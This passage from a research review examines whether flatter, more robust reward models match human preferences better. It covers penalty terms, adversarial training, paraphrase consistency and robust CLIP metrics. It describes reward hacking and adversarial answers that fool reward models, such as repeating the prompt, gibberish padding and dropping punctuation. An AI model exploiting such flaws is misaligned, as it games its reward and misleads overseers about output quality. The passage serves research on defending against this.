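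An experiment with a gold reward model could avoid the formatting problem and test a learned reward directly. Researchers would train some policies on the gold score and others on the score of a smaller model trained to imitate it, each with and without flattening. Any gain from flattening in the policies trained on the gold score would come from better optimisation. A larger gain in the policies trained on the imitation would be evidence that flattening also protects against the reward model's errors.

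## Whether smoother reward models predict unseen preferences better

Kim and Sim's hypothesis implies that a reward model should predict people's choices better where its surface is flat, whether or not anyone trains a policy on its scores. Gradient regularisation as Ackermann and colleagues use it can't test this, because it changes the policy and leaves the reward model unchanged.

Several teams have trained reward models to give steadier scores and measured their accuracy on new comparisons. Those working on language mostly used RewardBench and RM-Bench, whose makers chose or built pairs in which one answer is better, so the results reflect human preference only indirectly.

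### Penalising extreme scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, observed that Bradley-Terry training keeps pushing the scores of preferred and rejected answers apart. The length of the final layer's weights stays near 1, so most of the growth comes from the features, whose lengths become increasingly uneven. They blame this unevenness for errors on unfamiliar answers, and add a penalty to the loss:

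λ × (average score of all answers in the batch)²

They describe this as a penalty on extreme scores, but the formula only penalizes a batch whose average score is far from zero. Scores of 10 and −10 average zero and incur no penalty, while scores of 1 and 1 incur a penalty of λ. Their derivation makes the penalty's gradient for each answer proportional to that answer's own score, but it is proportional to the batch average. The penalty therefore doesn't limit the gap between the scores of two answers to one prompt, or how steeply the score changes around either answer.

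The penalty still had a clear effect on 8-billion-parameter reward models. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and varies the style of both. The wrong answer is styled more elaborately in hard comparisons, the correct answer is in easy ones, and the styles match in normal ones.

| Penalty strength λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
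| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 7.9 points and lowered it on easy ones by 6.5. A weaker preference for elaborate style would have this effect. If correct content adds c to an answer's score and elaborate style adds s, the correct answer leads by c − s in hard comparisons, c in normal ones and c + s in easy ones. Reducing s therefore raises accuracy on hard comparisons, lowers it on easy ones and doesn't affect normal ones. Accuracy on normal comparisons fell slightly, so the penalty doesn't seem to have made the model better at detecting errors.

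This could still be worthwhile. Hong, Lee and colleagues point out that in earlier research, hard accuracy was the best predictor of how well a policy turned out, and easy accuracy barely predicted it. A policy trained with the 0.001 version also gave answers 39% shorter than one trained with the ordinary reward model. But a general bias toward elaborate answers is a broad error, so correcting it gives little evidence about the steep parts of the reward surface.

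In a separate experiment with a gold reward model, the penalised models agreed with the gold model best, including on new prompts with answers from language models whose answers were not in the training data. Another version of the loss, which divided each score difference by the overall size of the two scores, did worse than ordinary training in every test. This suggests that the size of a score carries useful information. *BaseReward* (2025), which covers reward models that handle both images and text, tested a similar penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero, but left it out of the default training.

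### Training on the worst mix of examples

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) prepare a reward model for unfamiliar data by giving more weight to the comparisons the model currently gets wrong. A radius ρ limits how much the weights can change.

Suppose a batch contains five pairs with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.8. Ordinary training gives each pair 20% of the weight, so the average loss is 0.60. With ρ = 0.2, the method moves 20% of the total weight from the easiest pair to the hardest, and the weighted average rises to 0.94. With ρ = 1, it trains only on the hardest pair.

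They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Radius ρ | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

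The best average is 0.6 points above ordinary training, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5, so the two are about level. Accuracy rose on Reasoning but fell on Chat Hard, which contains trickier conversations. At ρ = 1, the reward model did no better than guessing. One likely reason is that the hardest pair in a batch is often mislabelled or has no clear winner.

This method doesn't control local flatness either. It reweights existing comparisons without adding near-copies of their answers, so the score can still change abruptly near any of those answers. Giving the hardest pairs extra weight may even make the surface steeper, if those pairs tend to be similar answers that should get different scores.

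### Scoring paraphrases alike

A closer test comes from Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*. They trained a reward model on rated answers and penalised it for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

(score − rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

A language model wrote the paraphrases, and α was 10. Penalising the difference for a single paraphrase flattens the reward surface along one kind of change that shouldn't matter much to people, but this method doesn't search for the worst paraphrase.

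They then altered the RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or quotation marks, and renaming variables in code. Some alterations are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program.

| Category | Original pairs, ordinary → paraphrase-trained | Altered pairs, ordinary → paraphrase-trained |
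|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 |

Accuracy on the original pairs fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points in all four categories. On altered pairs, it rose by 3 to 4 points in three categories and fell in Safety. Training on paraphrases caused part of the drop on the original pairs. When Wu and colleagues added the paraphrases as extra training examples without the penalty, accuracy on those pairs also fell in every category, though by less.

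The improvement came mostly from the stranger alterations. Subtracting the reported drops for paraphrases from the original accuracies gives a rough estimate of accuracy on paraphrased pairs alone. By this estimate, the paraphrase-trained model scored 89.1% on Chat, against 88.6% for the ordinary one. It scored about 2 points higher on Safety, but about 4 points lower on Chat Hard and 2 points lower on Reasoning. Making scores steadier under paraphrasing therefore didn't consistently improve accuracy, even on paraphrases.

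Wu and colleagues consider accuracy on altered pairs the better measure of quality, because a model that had memorised RewardBench could get every original pair right and every altered pair wrong. Memorisation is a serious concern when developers tune reward models with the benchmark in mind. It matters less here because both models were trained on HelpSteer2, a separate set of conversations.

The paraphrase-trained model was also better at choosing answers. In the best case, when each reward model picked from 64 answers to a prompt, a language model judge preferred the paraphrase-trained model's pick 59% of the time. A reward model can therefore be less accurate on ordinary pairs and still choose better from a large group, perhaps because the highest-scoring of 64 answers is more likely to be on top because of a scoring error.

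### Training on adversarial answers

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) search for mistakes much farther away. They train a policy to write answers that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. They add about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer and marked as rejected, and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer finds successful attacks.

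The perturbation here is a whole new answer. The search found that one leading reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation.

On RewardBench, adversarial training raised overall accuracy from 83.3% to 84.0%. Chat Hard rose from 61.2% to 64.0% (13 more of its 456 pairs) and Reasoning from 89.4% to 90.7%, but Chat fell from 97.2% to 96.1% and Safety from 85.4% to 85.1%. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so the benchmark wasn't truly held out. The benefits were much clearer in policy training, which could continue for about three times as many steps before reward hacking began.

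They also compared their attack with TextFooler, which replaces single words with synonyms. Four people judged whether each attack had produced an answer that was worse than an ordinary one but scored higher. Against three leading reward models, the researchers' attack succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases and TextFooler in 13% to 20%.

The comparison can't show that small edits rarely cause errors, though it seems at first to suggest that a text reward model's worst mistakes lie far from ordinary answers. If swapping a synonym raises the score but leaves the answer equally good, the reward model has made the kind of error that Kim and Sim's hypothesis concerns, yet the attack counts as a failure because the answer didn't get worse.

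### Flatter networks and picture similarity

The best evidence for flatness comes from research on pictures. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* compares networks with people on NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgements about which of two pictures looks more like a third. The researchers took networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers and trained them to give nearly the same list when each pixel value changed by up to 4 of its 255 steps. This training flattens the network directly, in the same space as S1.

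The table shows agreement with people on unaltered pictures, before and after the networks also trained on human judgements from NIGHTS.

| Network | Without NIGHTS training, ordinary → robust | With NIGHTS training, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1 → 91.1 | 94.8 → 95.3 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 85.1 → 90.6 | 94.5 → 95.7 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 → 90.6 | 95.4 → 95.3 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2 → 90.9 | 94.5 → 95.0 |

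Robust training brought CLIP 3 to 6 points closer to human judgement, although it used no human similarity judgements. The researchers suggest that it suppresses pixel patterns that are meaningless to people and makes the network rely more on features such as shape. Another kind of robust training, which uses category labels, gave even larger gains for two of the three CLIP networks.

Most of the robust networks' advantage disappeared, though, once the networks had been trained on human judgements. These trained networks are the closer comparison for reward models, because HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP trained on human choices. The robust networks were still more stable when an attacker altered the pictures. The ordinary ConvNeXt network's accuracy fell to zero, while the robust one's fell only to 85.6%. If reward models behaved the same way, flattening them would make them much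 harder to exploit and hardly change their accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Other ways of flattening a network reduce its accuracy more. LipSim, a similarity measure with a strict limit on its slope, was trained using another measure, DreamSim. On NIGHTS, DreamSim agrees with people 96.2% of the time, compared with 85.1% to 88.5% for versions of LipSim. LipSim's simpler network may explain part of the loss. On another dataset, of small distorted image patches, LipSim did as well as DreamSim or slightly better. The robust CLIP networks also lost accuracy at classifying ordinary photographs.

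Similarity is also a different judgement from preference. Two pictures can look alike even if one is slightly blurred, and people may care about the blur. The networks that Liu, Yang and colleagues flattened are more like reward models because they rate quality rather than similarity, and all four lost some accuracy on unaltered photographs.

### When a reward model is too insensitive

Wu and colleagues point out that a robust but low-quality model would be useless. They distinguish robustness to changes that preserve meaning from sensitivity to changes that alter it.

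Shrinking all scores equally does no harm to accuracy, but flattening can lower it by weakening some features more than others. The paraphrase penalty can do this. Suppose that ratings rise by one point for each unit of precise wording, and that a paraphrase shifts the precision up or down at random. Let V be the variance of precision among answers and v the variance of the shift. In a simple model whose score is b times the precision, the penalised loss is lowest at

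b = V / (V + αv)

When α = 10 and v is a tenth of V, b is 0.5, so the reward model weights precision half as much as people do.

Suppose answer A leads by 1 unit on precision and answer B leads by 0.7 units on how much of the question it covers. If both qualities matter equally, people favour A by 0.3 points. Paraphrasing doesn't change coverage, so its weight stays at 1, but the weight on precision is only 0.5 in the flattened model, which therefore favours B by 0.2 points. The penalty has reversed a correct ranking because it reduces the weight of anything a paraphrase changes, even if people care about it.

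Faulty paraphrases would make this worse, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample of theirs by hand. If a paraphrase replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", as in the RM-Bench example about Schrödinger's cat, the penalty for scoring the two versions differently would train the reward model to ignore the error.

Researchers can detect this failure by comparing score changes under harmless edits with those under edits that introduce an error, for example by dividing the first average by the second. If an ordinary model's scores change by 0.4 and 1.0, the ratio is 0.4. A flattened model with changes of 0.2 and 0.5 has the same ratio, so it separates errors from harmless edits no better than the ordinary model. A model with changes of 0.1 and 0.9 has a ratio of about 0.11 because its scores vary much less under harmless edits but still change almost as much when an edit introduces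 an error.

### A direct test

All these studies compare different reward models, and the training that changes a model's flatness also changes much else about it. Kim and Sim's hypothesis, however, is about different places on the surface of a single model. Testing it directly would require one fixed reward model and a large set of human comparisons not used to train it. For images, researchers could test HPSv2 on the human choices collected to train PickScore.

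For each pair of responses, researchers would measure how far the higher score can fall and the lower score can rise within a small distance, then add the two amounts. They would sort the pairs by this total and compare how often the reward model agrees with people on steep pairs, where the total is large, and on flat pairs, where it is small.

The score gap needs a control, because a reward model is usually right more often when its two scores are far apart. In this invented example, the steep pairs tend to have larger gaps:

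| | Small gap | Large gap | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pairs | 65% of 800 correct | 90% of 200 correct | 70% |
| Steep pairs | 55% of 200 correct | 85% of 800 correct | 79% |

The reward model looks more accurate on steep pairs overall, although it is less accurate on them at either gap.

Researchers also need to control for distance from the training data, since the reward surface may be steeper around unfamiliar outputs and those outputs may be harder to judge. They can estimate this distance by training several reward models on different parts of the data and measuring how much the models' scores for an output differ. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score on adversarial answers, but only −0.05 on ordinary ones. Disagreement may therefore be too crude to distinguish among ordinary outputs, so researchers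 could also measure how far each output's features are from those of the nearest training example.

A logistic regression can combine these measurements:

log-odds that the model is right = a + b × score gap + c × distance from training data + d × sharpness

A clearly negative d would support Kim and Sim. A value near zero would mean that steepness does not help predict preferences once the gap and the distance are known, and a positive value would favour the view that steepness carries the preference signal. Several people should judge each pair, because the reward surface might be steep in the same places where people disagree. The set should include outputs from policies that have hacked the reward, as in the proposed test of glossy pictures.

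The test does not need to be very large. If accuracy were 70% on flat pairs and 65% on steep ones, about 1,400 pairs of each kind would be enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. Detecting a 2-point difference as reliably would take about 8,400 of each.

No published study appears to have tested whether smoother reward models predict unseen human preferences better. The closest work is Kim and Sim's correlation and the test in which Ono and colleagues sorted summaries by radius, but both used other reward models in place of people.
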